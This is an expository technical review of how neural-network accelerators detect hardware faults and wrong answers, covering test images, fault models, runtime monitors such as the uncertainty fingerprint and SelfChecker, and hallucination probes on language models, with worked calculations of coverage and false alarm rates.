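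The amount of damage matters more than either of these points. ResNet-18, one of the ImageNet networks, has 11.7 million 8-bit weights. The lowest fault rate in the experiment, 0.02% of the bits, flips about 18,700 bits at once. The lowest rate that Meng and colleagues used, 0.01%, would flip about 800 bits in a network with a million 8-bit weights. Neither experiment measured how often the test detects a single flipped bit, the fault that most discussions of damaged memory start with.

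Coverage can fall steeply as the damage gets smaller. The survey by Porsia and colleagues describes a test by Kundu and Basu in which 30 generated images detected all damaged digit-reading networks at a fault rate of 0.4%, but only 40% of them at 0.025%. Coverage also depends on the kind of fault. In a test by Chaudhuri and colleagues, also from the survey, 10 or 11 images detected 90% of the faults in the sign and exponent bits of a systolic array's 32-bit numbers, but the same method detected only 30% of those in the mantissa bits. This matches the finding that flips in the exponent do most of the harm to a network. The same test would have shown much better coverage if only exponent faults had been injected.

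High fault rates are plausible for memristors, since a change in temperature affects every cell at once and many cells may be stuck. But in ordinary memory with error-correcting codes, most faults are small and isolated, and an operator can learn little about those from the published percentages. Even for the injected faults, 1,000 detections in 1,000 runs only show, with 95% confidence, that the test misses fewer than about three in 1,000. Ahmed and Tahoori acknowledge that their coverage may not include every fault that could occur.

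So 100% coverage doesn't show that a test will catch faults of a different kind or size, but coverage is still useful for comparing two tests on the same damage. For example, Meng and colleagues compared their images with an earlier set of 50 low-confidence pictures. Their set missed fewer faults at rates above 0.02%, with less than half as many images.

### Fault models return in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly returned to explicit fault models for particular hardware, instead of trying to detect any change at all. Serlis, Xun and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Testing of a RRAM-based AI Accelerator Core*, criticise earlier tests of memristor chips for relying on "abstract and unrealistic fault models". They simulated the circuit instead of flipping bits in a software copy, and inserted physical defects such as broken connections and unwanted bridges between wires, with resistances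 from 10 ohms to 5 million ohms. They then used an optimisation program to find the smallest set of test patterns that detects every detectable defect, which contained only three patterns.

Coverage was 85%, well below the figures from the image tests, but it is measured against a list of defects that another engineer can inspect and extend. Most of the gap comes from short circuits on the wires that switch cells on, which none of the patterns could reveal. In the comparison by Serlis and colleagues, their test took 0.32 seconds on a 128-by-128 array and two image tests took 0.03 and 0.11 seconds, which doesn't support their conclusion that such tests are faster than tests with images. The patterns also require writing new values to the cells, so a chip in service would have to reload its weights afterwards.

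The systolic-array test in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) keeps the network's weights in place. An array is too small to hold a whole network, so it loads the weights in blocks, or tiles. After each tile loads, the test sends four stored inputs through the array and compares the results with the expected ones. In a simulation of every stuck-at fault in the array's logic gates, the test detected 88.7% of the faults after the first layer of ResNet50, an image-recognition network. Coverage rose as later layers brought in new weights, but it can't reach 100% because the network's own weights are not varied enough to expose every fault.

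This matters less than it may seem, because a fault that the current weights can't expose also can't harm the current calculation, and the test runs again when the next tile arrives. If the four responses are correct, the array will almost certainly compute correctly for the tile it currently holds. In this case, 88.7% coverage of a known list of faults is more informative than 100% coverage of faults that an experimenter chose to inject. The extra hardware takes up 3% of the array's area.

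Four inputs can reveal a faulty column of the array but not which multiplier in it has failed. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) locates the multiplier by using inputs that have no common factors, such as 3, 5 and 7. Each column computes a sum of weights times inputs, so if one stored weight is off by e, the column's result is off by e times the input for that row. When every input is 1, the result is off by e whichever row has the fault. With inputs of 3, 5 and 7, a result that is off by 10 must come from a fault in the second row, since 10 is divisible by 5 but not by 3 or 7, and e must be 2.

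If the result is off by 15, the fault could be in the first row with e = 5 or in the second with e = 3. A second pass with different inputs, say 1, 2 and 3, tells the two apart, because the result is then off by 5 in the first case and by 6 in the second. A single flipped bit doesn't require the second pass, because it changes the weight by a power of two, which has no odd factors to confuse with the inputs. For 16-bit weights and arrays of up to 256 by 256, one pass finds the right row with probability above 98%. Fault injection with weights from a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, agreed with the calculation.

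Venkatasubramanian and colleagues explicitly assume that each column has at most one faulty weight register, that the fault is permanent, and that the stored weight is wrong during the test. To expose dormant stuck bits, the tester must also load patterns such as all zeros and all ones. Faults in the input registers or in the multiplying and adding circuits follow different arithmetic, and FLARE does not locate them.

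## Detecting a damaged network from each answer it gives

*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) defines transient faults as bit flips that occur while the network processes a single image and are gone afterwards. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a chip usually loads the weights once, so a flipped weight bit affects every later answer. The chip overwrites the activations with each new input, so a flipped activation bit affects only the current answer.

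A periodic test almost never catches such a brief fault. Suppose a car's camera network processes 30 pictures per second, and 15 of the 1,800 pictures in each minute are stored test images. A fault that lasts for one picture has a 0.8% chance of occurring during a test image, and if it does, it hasn't affected any picture of the road. The test also leaves the car without new camera results for half a second every minute. Ahmed and Tahoori (2024), in *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, propose a test for networks that cannot pause for testing. It computes one extra number along with each answer, so it needs no stored images.

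### The uncertainty fingerprint

Most image networks have a backbone, which extracts features from the picture, and a head, which turns those features into scores. Ahmed and Tahoori add a second head that receives the same activations from the backbone. It computes its own weighted sums, the largest of which is the "uncertainty fingerprint", F. Designers can choose the number of sums regardless of the number of classes.

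Training has two steps. The designers first train the backbone and the ordinary head in the usual way. They then freeze those weights and adjust only the second head, so that F comes as close as possible to 1 for every picture. For a batch of N pictures, this step minimises

L = α · (1/N) · Σₙ (1 − Fₙ)²

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the adjustment. If α is 1 and three pictures give F values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, L is (0.01 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.017. No damaged network takes part in the training. The idea is that a fault changes the activations that reach the second head, and since training fitted this head only to sound activations, F should move away from 1.

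The second step uses the 20% of the training pictures that the designers held out of the first step. The backbone's weights already fit the other 80% closely, so its activations for those pictures would not be typical of what the second head receives in use. Although randomly altering the pictures often helps ordinary training, Ahmed and Tahoori also advise against it in this step, because a head that gives the same F despite such alterations may also give the same F despite damage.

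F varies from picture to picture even in an undamaged network. The designers therefore run the undamaged network on a separate set of pictures and store two limits, l and h, such that 2.5% of the F values lie below l and 5% lie above h. In service, the chip checks F for every answer and reports a fault if F < l or F > h. With limits of 0.93 and 1.06, for example, it would report a fault for an F of 0.88.

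About 7.5% of sound answers fall outside these limits by design, so some false alarms are inevitable. The designers also discard extreme values of F before finally adjusting the limits, which can narrow the range further. The false alarm rates on the four networks they tested were 7.25%, 9.72%, 11.17% and 12.5%.

All four were binary networks, whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Three classified pictures (CIFAR-10 objects, house numbers and flowers), and the fourth marked tumours in breast images. Ahmed and Tahoori simulated stuck bits and random flips in the weights and activations, with 100 runs of fault injection. They defined coverage as the share of a damaged network's answers that raise an alarm, whether or not the answers are wrong.

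Median coverage was close to 100% in most cases where the damage had cut accuracy by more than 20%. The lowest median was about 85%, for the CIFAR-10 network with 15% of its bits stuck. With 5% stuck, that network's coverage was only about 20%, which Ahmed and Tahoori consider relatively harmless because accuracy had fallen by only 2%. The same network also raises an alarm for 9.72% of its answers when undamaged, so a single alarm is weak evidence of this kind of damage.

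The second head adds only 0.2% to 5.5% to the number of weights and less than 0.05% to the arithmetic. Holding back a fifth of the training pictures may lower accuracy by up to one percentage point. Wider limits lowered the false alarm rates to between 5.75% and 8.65%, but coverage fell by about two points. This was an advance at the time, since an earlier method caught every fault on CIFAR-10 only with a false alarm rate of 45% to 69%.

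These results date from January 2024 and apply to small binary networks with heavy damage. In a network with 11 million one-bit weights, a fault rate of 5% means 550,000 wrong bits at once. By contrast, *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) assumes at most one fault per run, because brief faults seldom occur in the time a network takes to produce an answer. The fingerprint experiments are therefore more relevant to badly worn memory than to the isolated brief faults that periodic tests miss.

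### Two later designs

In *DOC*, a 2025 paper from the Politecnico di Torino, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues injected 4,160 lasting faults, one at a time, into the 32-bit weights of ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 network. Most of the wrong answers came from flips in the highest exponent bit, which produce enormous activations. About 1.4% came from faults that had no visible effect on the internal values, so the detector works in two phases.

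In phase 1, the detector adds up the activations after each convolutional layer, the kind of layer that extracts features in image networks. It raises an alarm if a sum exceeds

t₁ = μ + 6σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums in the sound network, taken from the layer with the highest mean. If μ is 1,000 and σ is 50, the limit is 1,300. Sound pictures almost never exceed a limit six standard deviations above the mean, and this phase alone caught 98.53% of the wrong answers that the faults caused.

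Phase 2 uses the gap between the two highest output scores. A small gap means the input image lies near a decision boundary, so the detector runs a few stored test images through the network and compares their labels with those the undamaged network gave. With 21 stored images, the two phases together covered 99.67% of the wrong answers.

The detection rate is lower if one counts faults instead of wrong answers. Of the 645 faults that changed at least one answer, phase 1 caught only 17%, and both phases together caught 92.5%. The rates differ because a few faults cause nearly all the wrong answers. A flip in the highest exponent bit can cause wrong answers for almost every picture, while a subtler fault may cause only one or two in 2,000. The 99.67% figure matters most to someone who wants few wrong answers, and the 92.5% figure to someone who wants to know whether the chip is damaged.

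The stored images also require a lot of computation. About 5.5% of pictures have a small enough gap to start phase 2, so 21 stored images add an average of 0.055 × 21 ≈ 1.16 runs of the network per answer, more than the one extra run needed to compute every answer twice. Five images add about 0.28 runs and still cover 99.62% of the wrong answers and 86.75% of the faults, which looks like the better trade-off.

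Phase 1 depends on faults producing unusually large values. *DeepDyve* (2020) found that a similar limit failed on quantized networks, which store each number in only a few bits. The largest activation there never left its normal range, even when a fault changed the answer. Turco and colleagues are working on a version for quantized networks.

In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) detect faults with a small second network, the supervisor, whose only input is the main network's output scores. The supervisor relies on patterns in the scores of the classes the main network didn't choose, as well as the score of the one it did. In one example, a flipped bit made a digit-reading network label a handwritten 5 as a 7. The score for 6 is normally the lowest when the digit really is a 7, but here it was among the highest. Apart from the winning score, the scores still looked like those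 of a 5.

The supervisor learns such patterns from examples of damage. Cano-Páez and colleagues flipped single bits in the main network's weights and biases and recorded the scores. Half of the training examples were wrong answers caused by a flip, a quarter were right answers despite a flip, and a quarter came from the undamaged network. Across five networks, the supervisor caught 91% to 95% of the wrong answers, with false alarm rates between 2.6% and 12%. It added at most about 1% to the number of parameters and required no changes to the main network.

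After training on single bit flips, the supervisor handled some amounts of damage better than others. With MobileNetV3, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, ESupNNet's accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points when one bit in a million was wrong, but by 1.7 points when one in 10,000 was. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest that heavier damage disrupts the pattern of scores more clearly.

| Detector | What it observes | Faults used to build it | Main result |
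|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty fingerprint | One extra output | None | Median coverage near 100% for severe damage, about 20% for one case of mild damage |
| Torino detector | Layer sums, the gap between the top two scores, and stored images | Lasting faults in 32-bit weights | 99.67% of wrong answers, 92.5% of harmful faults |
| ESupNNet | All output scores | Single bit flips in weights and biases | 91–95% of wrong answers |

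The fingerprint is the only one of the three that needs no list of faults in advance. The Torino team used injected faults to choose the stored images and the gap that starts phase 2. They tested the detector on new images, but with faults from the same set of 4,160. The results for both later designs are therefore more detailed, but they apply to the kinds of fault the designers had already chosen.

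### Why most alarms are false

When damage is rare, a detector with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 comes from a damaged network, and a detector catches 99% of these with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million answers, 100 come from a damaged network, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 answers from undamaged networks, which is 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

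In general, if p is the share of answers from a damaged network, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. The fingerprint's false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.72%, so even if it caught every damaged answer, only about 1 alarm in 970 would be real. At that rate, a camera processing 30 pictures per second would raise about three false alarms every second.

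This problem can be hard to see in the published figures because experimenters test on far more damage than occurs in service. On EfficientNetV2, the best of the five networks in the ESupNNet experiments, 97% of the alarms were real, but half of the test answers were wrong because of a flipped bit. If a flipped bit made only 1 answer in 10,000 wrong, about 1 in 270 of the same detector's alarms would be real.

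An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If the damage is permanent and the alarms are independent, a detector that requires three in a row will flag 97% of damaged networks (0.99³), but only one in a million groups of three sound answers (0.01³). With 1 network in 10,000 damaged, about 99% of these triple alarms would be real.

Requiring three alarms in a row doesn't work for a fault that affects only one answer. The next two answers are sound, so both would have to trigger false alarms, and the chance of three alarms is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. The rule removes nearly all false alarms, but it also misses nearly all brief faults.

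False alarms are rarely independent. If one picture from a dark tunnel puts F outside its limits, the next 50 probably will too. Counting alarms over a long stretch of varied pictures is safer. The CIFAR-10 network in the fingerprint experiments would raise about 97 alarms per 1,000 answers when undamaged and about 200 with 5% of its bits stuck. If the answers are independent, a limit of 150 would separate the two cases almost perfectly, even though a single alarm hardly distinguishes them. At 30 pictures per second, counting over 1,000 answers would take about 33 seconds, and it would still miss a fault that lasted for only one picture.

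### Running the same input again

For brief faults, the operator can repeat the calculation instead. In *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a small program to check the main network's output scores. If the scores look damaged, the system runs the same input again. A brief fault will have gone by then, so the second answer matches what the undamaged network would give. If the program raises another alarm, the system treats the first alarm as false or as the result of an ordinary mistake by the network, and keeps the answer.

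A false alarm now only adds computing time. Reviriego and colleagues let the system repeat 10% of sound answers, whereas checking every answer by running it twice would repeat all of them. They tested two versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, on three collections of pictures. The program caught 95.3% to 99.6% of the wrong answers caused by flipped bits in the more accurate version, and 67.8% to 95.4% in the less accurate one. A less accurate network often spreads its scores over several classes even when it is undamaged, which makes damage harder to recognise.

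The checking program ran thousands of times faster than CLIP. Language models are harder to check, according to *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024), because they score tens of thousands of possible words or word fragments at each step, and an answer may take hundreds of steps. CLED therefore checks the linguistic features of the text rather than the scores.

Running the input again doesn't reveal a permanent fault, because the damaged network gives the same wrong answer twice and the system accepts it as an ordinary mistake. Reviriego and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the chip reloads its parameters for each run and that the error doesn't return. Cano-Páez and colleagues advise reloading the parameters before repeating the calculation. This repairs a flipped bit if the stored copy is sound, but it doesn't repair a broken multiplier.

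Stored test images have the opposite weakness. They can confirm permanent damage, but a brief fault will have vanished before they run. An operator could use both methods by repeating the input after an alarm, then running the stored images if the answer stays the same. A sound network will reproduce the images' recorded labels, so running them should add almost no false alarms.

### Unusual inputs

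All these detectors learn what is normal from ordinary pictures, so an unusual picture may look like damage. Ahmed and Tahoori assume that the pictures in service resemble those used in training. Ahmed's doctoral thesis, *Scalable and Efficient Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction in Edge-AI Accelerators* (2024), treats unfamiliar data and faulty hardware as separate sources of uncertainty. The fingerprint combines them in one number, so an operator who sees F leave its range cannot tell which one caused it.

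Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, show that a detector can often use a network's internal values to distinguish harmful memory faults from poor input images. A harmful memory fault typically makes a few activations very large, while image noise or blur shifts many activations slightly. Their detector adds up the activations in each feature map (the output of one filter in a layer), then records the minimum, the maximum and every tenth percentile in between of these sums. A memory fault mainly moves the maximum, while a poor image also moves the middle of the range.

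A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no comparisons, then identifies the cause as noise, blur, low contrast or a memory fault. Averaged over these causes, 94% to 98% of its reports were correct on the networks tested. It performed nearly as well using only two to four of the recorded values. The most common mistake was a false report of noise, and on ResNet-50 about a quarter of the noise reports were wrong.

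This answers the objection well for the three kinds of poor picture in the experiment, but the tree was trained on examples of all three. An overturned lorry in clear weather is not one of these kinds, and nobody knows how the tree would classify it. Stored test images are more dependable here because they don't change with the scene in front of the camera.

The objection applies especially to ESupNNet. Its designers trained the supervisor, and measured its false alarm rate, only on pictures that the undamaged network labels correctly. The published rate therefore leaves out the roughly 19% of pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong without any fault. An alarm on one of these would be a false report of damage, though it might still be a useful warning of an ordinary mistake, which other detectors are built to detect.

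### A detector on damaged hardware

The detector may also run on the hardware it checks. If one of the sums in the fingerprint's second head sticks at 1, F cannot fall below 1, because F is the largest of the sums. Damage that would have lowered F then goes unnoticed. If the other sums stay below 1, F has the perfect score of 1 for every picture. A fault that pushes F out of its range is less dangerous because it causes a stream of alarms that somebody will investigate.

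Damage to the main network can also disrupt the detector's calculations. Geissler and colleagues found that adding up faulty activations produced infinite or undefined numbers at rates of 0.2% to 5.1%. These are easy to recognise, so they do little harm if the system treats them as alarms. A wrong but plausible sum is harder to notice. Cano-Páez and colleagues describe injecting faults into the main network only, so their detection rates apply to an undamaged supervisor.

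The usual reply is that detectors are small enough to protect separately. ESupNNet's supervisor needs only the output scores, 10 or 1,000 numbers per picture, and could run on another chip or in two copies whose results must agree. The fingerprint's second head could move to another chip, but that chip would need the backbone's activations for every picture. Neither arrangement protects against a fault in the shared power supply or clock.

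An operator can also test the detector, just as one can test a chip's checking circuit, with an input designed to raise an alarm. For the fingerprint, this could be a picture for which the undamaged network's F lies well outside the limits. If no alarm follows, something in the detector or the network has changed. The check interrupts the service for only one picture, but as with any periodic test, a fault can go undetected until the next check.

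## Detecting wrong answers from an undamaged network

Most of a network's wrong answers are not caused by damage. Even with every weight intact, one version of VGG-16 mislabels about 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Integrity checks can't catch these mistakes, and a correctness check would need the true labels, which aren't available while the network is in service.

The network's own top score is an unreliable way to detect wrong answers. A low score suggests doubt, but 75% of that network's wrong answers had a top score above 70%, and 63% had one above 80%. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, therefore used the inner layers instead. They built on a finding by Kaya and colleagues that an inner layer's activations sometimes point to the right answer, which the last layers then change to a wrong one.

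### How SelfChecker works

Their program, SelfChecker, first runs the training pictures through the finished network and sorts each layer's activations by the true class of the picture. For every combination of layer and class, it estimates how common any given activation is. For a single unit, the estimate is

f(x) = (1 / (m · h)) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

where x₁ to xₘ are the activations for the m training pictures of that class, K is a bell curve and h sets its width. The formula places a small bell curve on each training value and adds the curves up, so f is high where the training values cluster.

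Suppose that three cat pictures produced activations of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.6 in a unit, that three dog pictures produced 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and that h is 0.5. A new picture with an activation of 1.9 has a density of about 0.52 under the cat curve and 0.09 under the dog curve, so it is more like the cats. SelfChecker estimates each class's density from all of a layer's activations together, leaving out units that hardly vary, and takes the class with the highest density as that layer's inferred class.

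SelfChecker then compares the class inferred from each layer with the network's final answer. In one example from the paper, a network with three feature-extracting layers misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The inferred classes are 1, 6 and 6, so two of the three differ from the answer. For a handwritten 3 that the network classifies correctly, the inferred classes are 3, 3 and 2, so only one differs. SelfChecker provisionally raises an alarm when the inferred classes differ from the answer for at least half of the layers it uses.

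Consulting every layer works badly because some layers respond to misleading details, so SelfChecker chooses a separate combination of layers for each possible answer. For the answer "cat", for example, it takes the labelled validation pictures that the network classified as cats and tries every combination of layers on them, which means 65,535 combinations for a 16-layer network. SelfChecker keeps the combination with the highest F1 score, a measure that is high only if the alarms catch most mistakes and are mostly right. For VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, using the chosen layers instead of all 16 raised the share of mistakes caught from 33% to 51% and the false alarm rate from 2.5% to 3.5%.

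A second selection of layers produces an alternative answer, which Xiao and colleagues call advice. The advice takes into account which classes the network tends to confuse, since a network is more likely to mistake a 1 for a 7 than for a 2. If the advice matches the network's original answer, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. If the first group of layers triggered no alarm but the advice differs from the original answer, SelfChecker raises one. On another Fashion-MNIST network, this second step cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while mistakes caught fell only from 402 to 376.

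### What SelfChecker caught

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on three kinds of image network and four collections of pictures. On average, it raised an alarm for 60.56% of the wrong answers and 2.04% of the right ones. Results varied widely between combinations of network and collection, as the four of ten in the table show. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Pictures and network | Network's accuracy | Wrong answers caught | False alarm rate | Alarms that were right |
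|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ConvNet | 99.36% | 62.50% | 0.23% | about 64% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 92.13% | 41.55% | 0.51% | about 87% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.17% | 49.30% | 1.16% | about 78% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), VGG-16 | 66.79% | 84.22% | 6.57% | about 86% |

Most of these alarms were correct, unlike most alarms for hardware damage, because wrong answers are much more common than damage. Even undamaged, these networks get between one in 150 and one in three answers wrong. If an operator set aside the roughly 490 flagged answers from the CIFAR-10 network, the error rate would fall from 7.8% for all answers to 4.2% for the rest.

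The advice was much less useful than the alarms. It raised accuracy by 0.138 percentage points on average for networks with ten classes, but lowered it by about 0.65 points for networks with 100 classes. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, accepting the advice corrected a net 24 answers in 10,000. Detecting that several layers contradict an answer is easier than identifying the correct answer.

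Xiao and colleagues also tested SelfChecker on two networks that steer a self-driving car. It caught 99% and 93% of the anomalies, but the published scores imply that only about a third of its alarms were right for one network and just under a quarter for the other. It was also slow, taking 35 milliseconds on average to check an ordinary picture, which is longer than the interval between frames from a camera that takes 30 pictures per second.

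All of this describes small image networks in 2021. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to pictures that an attacker has altered to mislead the network. The new version detected 70.09% of these pictures on average and raised false alarms on 5.77% of right answers.

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) reran the original program on the one network its makers released. The program caught 63.99% of the network's mistakes with a false alarm rate of 2.97%, close to the published 61.89% and 2.04%. The check was slow for a network of only 2.9 million weights. Preparing it took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory, and running it took another 23 minutes.

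SelfChecker was harder to apply to other data. It crashed on tables of bank customers and house prices until Pinconschi and colleagues changed its density calculation. The repaired version seems to have flagged most of the right answers on the bank data as wrong, but those figures are doubtful because the results include 538 wrong answers for networks that, according to the same paper, made only about 200.

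### Stored on-off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an earlier, simpler monitor that uses a single layer. For a layer whose units replace negative sums with zero, Cheng and colleagues write the state as a string of bits, with 1 for a unit that is on (a positive activation) and 0 for one that is off. After training, they run the training pictures through the network again and store the pattern for every picture it labels correctly, with a separate set for each class.

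In service, the monitor compares each new picture's pattern with those stored for the class the network has chosen. Requiring an exact match would flag too many correct answers, so the designers allow a certain number of bits to differ. Suppose the stored pattern for "car" is 1011 and one bit may differ. If the network labels a picture "car" and its pattern is 1001, the picture passes because only the third bit differs. A pattern of 0100 would raise an alarm because all four bits differ.

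A layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns, and 821 of them lie within two bits of any given one. The monitor stores patterns in a binary decision diagram instead of listing them individually. This is a compact branching chart that can represent a huge set of bit strings, and checking whether a string is in the set takes at most one step per unit. In practice these diagrams handle about 200 units, so for larger layers the designers monitor only the units that most influence the answer.

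Cheng and colleagues tested a digit-reading network that misread 1.19% of its validation images. Their percentages give the following counts for 10,000 digits, 119 of them misread.

| Allowed distance | Digits flagged | Flagged digits that were wrong | Share of the 119 mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 bit | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 bits | 60 | 19 | 16% |

At every distance, most of the flagged answers were right. A second network, which reads traffic signs, had a monitor for stop signs only. With an allowed distance of three bits, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the pictures, and the network had misread 54.54% of those. This share is much higher than for the first network, but the percentages fit a set of only 240 pictures, in which case the monitor would have flagged eleven pictures, six of them misread.

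Cheng and colleagues stress a guarantee that statistical detectors can't offer. When the monitor reports an unseen pattern, that pattern is absent from the stored set, which they expect to make such a monitor easier to certify. But an unseen pattern doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. The monitor raises no false alarms in the sense of flagging familiar patterns, yet 684 of the 766 alarms in the first row flagged right answers. A more modest use is to track the number of unseen patterns over weeks. A rise suggests that the pictures have changed since training and that the network may need an update, whether or not any single answer was wrong.

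Later designs record more than whether each unit is on or off. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes monitors that store the range of each unit's activation or use several bits per unit. With several bits per unit, the number of differing bits no longer has a clear meaning. For example, if 01 and 10 stand for neighbouring levels of activation, moving up one level changes two bits.

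### Do wrong answers leave a trace?

The argument for all these monitors is that wrong answers tend to leave unusual or inconsistent traces inside the network. Engineers could therefore catch mistakes by measuring those traces, without needing a fault model that lists the causes.

Suppose a network's training pictures nearly always showed wolves in snow and huskies on grass. The network confidently answers "wolf" when shown a husky in snow, but correctly answers "husky" when shown one on a red sofa under a disco light.

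Wrong answers do tend to leave traces in the activations. In the experiment with digits, 32% of the answers whose on-off patterns lay more than two bits from any stored pattern were wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. But 100 of the 119 misread digits had patterns within two bits of a stored one. The husky in snow may also leave no trace. If the network learned to recognise wolves partly by the snow, the picture produces much the same activations in each layer as a training picture of a wolf, so the layers agree and the on-off pattern is already stored. The husky on the sofa is the opposite case, because the network answers correctly despite unusual activations.

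A more precise monitor would not fix either case, because it would still measure only the distance from past examples. The current monitor already measures correctly that the husky in the snow produces an ordinary pattern and that the sofa picture produces an unfamiliar one.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because SelfChecker replaces a list of causes with a collection of mistakes. It chooses its layers by how well they reveal the network's errors on the validation pictures. If these came from the same source as the training pictures, they contain hardly any huskies in snow, so the selection doesn't favour layers that would reveal a mistake on such a picture. They would also contain few sofas and disco lights, so the measured false alarm rate doesn't apply to such scenes. Xiao and colleagues state that SelfChecker assumes the training and validation pictures are representative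 of the pictures the network receives in service.

Prophecy, a third program in the comparison by Pinconschi and colleagues, learns rules about activations from pictures that the network labelled correctly and incorrectly. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 4.9% of the mistakes, because the network had fitted its training pictures so well that there were few mistakes to learn from. When trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Prophecy caught 74% of the mistakes but also flagged 18% of the right answers.

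The argument therefore supports only the claim that monitors of this kind catch a useful share of the mistakes that resemble known ones or occur on unfamiliar inputs. They are least reliable for mistakes that the network learned from its training data.

### Runtime verification

Aerospace engineers use the term runtime verification for programs that check a running system's behaviour against written criteria. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues proposed applying this to neural networks. Developers would write down the system's requirements, identify the inputs, outputs and intermediate results that could violate them, and attach a monitor to each. They would then test the monitors and keep logs in service to find failures the monitors missed.

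The missing specification becomes a problem at the third step of their proposal. They accept that one generally can't describe a violation precisely for a trained network, so the monitors have to track surrogates, such as how far the current inputs have drifted from the training data. Surrogates make the monitors easier to test, because a developer can add noise to some pictures and, without knowing the right answer for any of them, check whether the drift monitor responds. But a monitor can pass all its tests and still fail to flag the husky in snow. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues illustrate the framework with a design for a heart-disease diagnosis system and leave measuring accuracy to the papers whose monitors they recommend.

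Some control tasks do have a written criterion. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) concerns networks that steer a machine and come with a certificate, a second function whose values are meant to prove that the machine stays within safe limits. That function is often a neural network too, so it may be wrong in places. During operation, a monitor estimates which states the machine could reach and checks the certificate's conditions there. This is feasible because a network made of on-off units is a linear function as long as its on-off pattern stays the same. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can switch to a safe fallback. The researchers demonstrated this on a task in which one satellite approaches another.

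A monitor that checks whether a system stays within given limits needs no examples of past mistakes, because the limits define what counts as a violation. No one can write a comparable condition for checking the answer "this photograph shows a husky", and writing one for a paragraph of text is even harder.

### Probes on language models

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and at every token each layer produces a long list of activations called a hidden state. Researchers use hidden states to look for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the model's source material doesn't support. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong. Researchers train the probe on answers labelled right or wrong.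 Its output reflects how much an answer resembles those examples, and it doesn't need a recorded response to the same input, as an exact comparison of internal values would.

Most papers rate probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports values between 0.904 and 1.000 for probes on three models with seven to eight billion weights. Each probe used a single layer near the middle or in the later part of the model. Detectors that compare several answers to the same question scored at most 0.541.

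These figures are weaker support for internal traces than they look, because the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections and found that four, as commonly used, put the answer text into the prompt. In HaluEval, one of the four, the wording of right and wrong answers differs so much that a program that only compared texts, with no access to the model, scored 0.98. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model had to write the answers itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu criticise two of Aiersilan's four collections, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, so part of the near-perfect ranking may come from the wording of the answers.

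The probes did well on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, where DRIFT reached 0.915 and a much simpler probe from 2023 reached 0.911. Even these scores call for some caution, because the text comparison scored 0.77 on the same collection. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from supplied documents and experts mark the unsupported statements, both probes scored about 0.47, no better than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although their own results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

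The most important experiment for a detector in service tested DRIFT on collections other than the one it was trained on. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.804 on new HaluBench questions and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five collections. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.307 on HaluBench, meaning it usually ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. If an operator installed such a probe and then got a different kind of question, the probe would still produce scores, but they would carry little or no information about mistakes.

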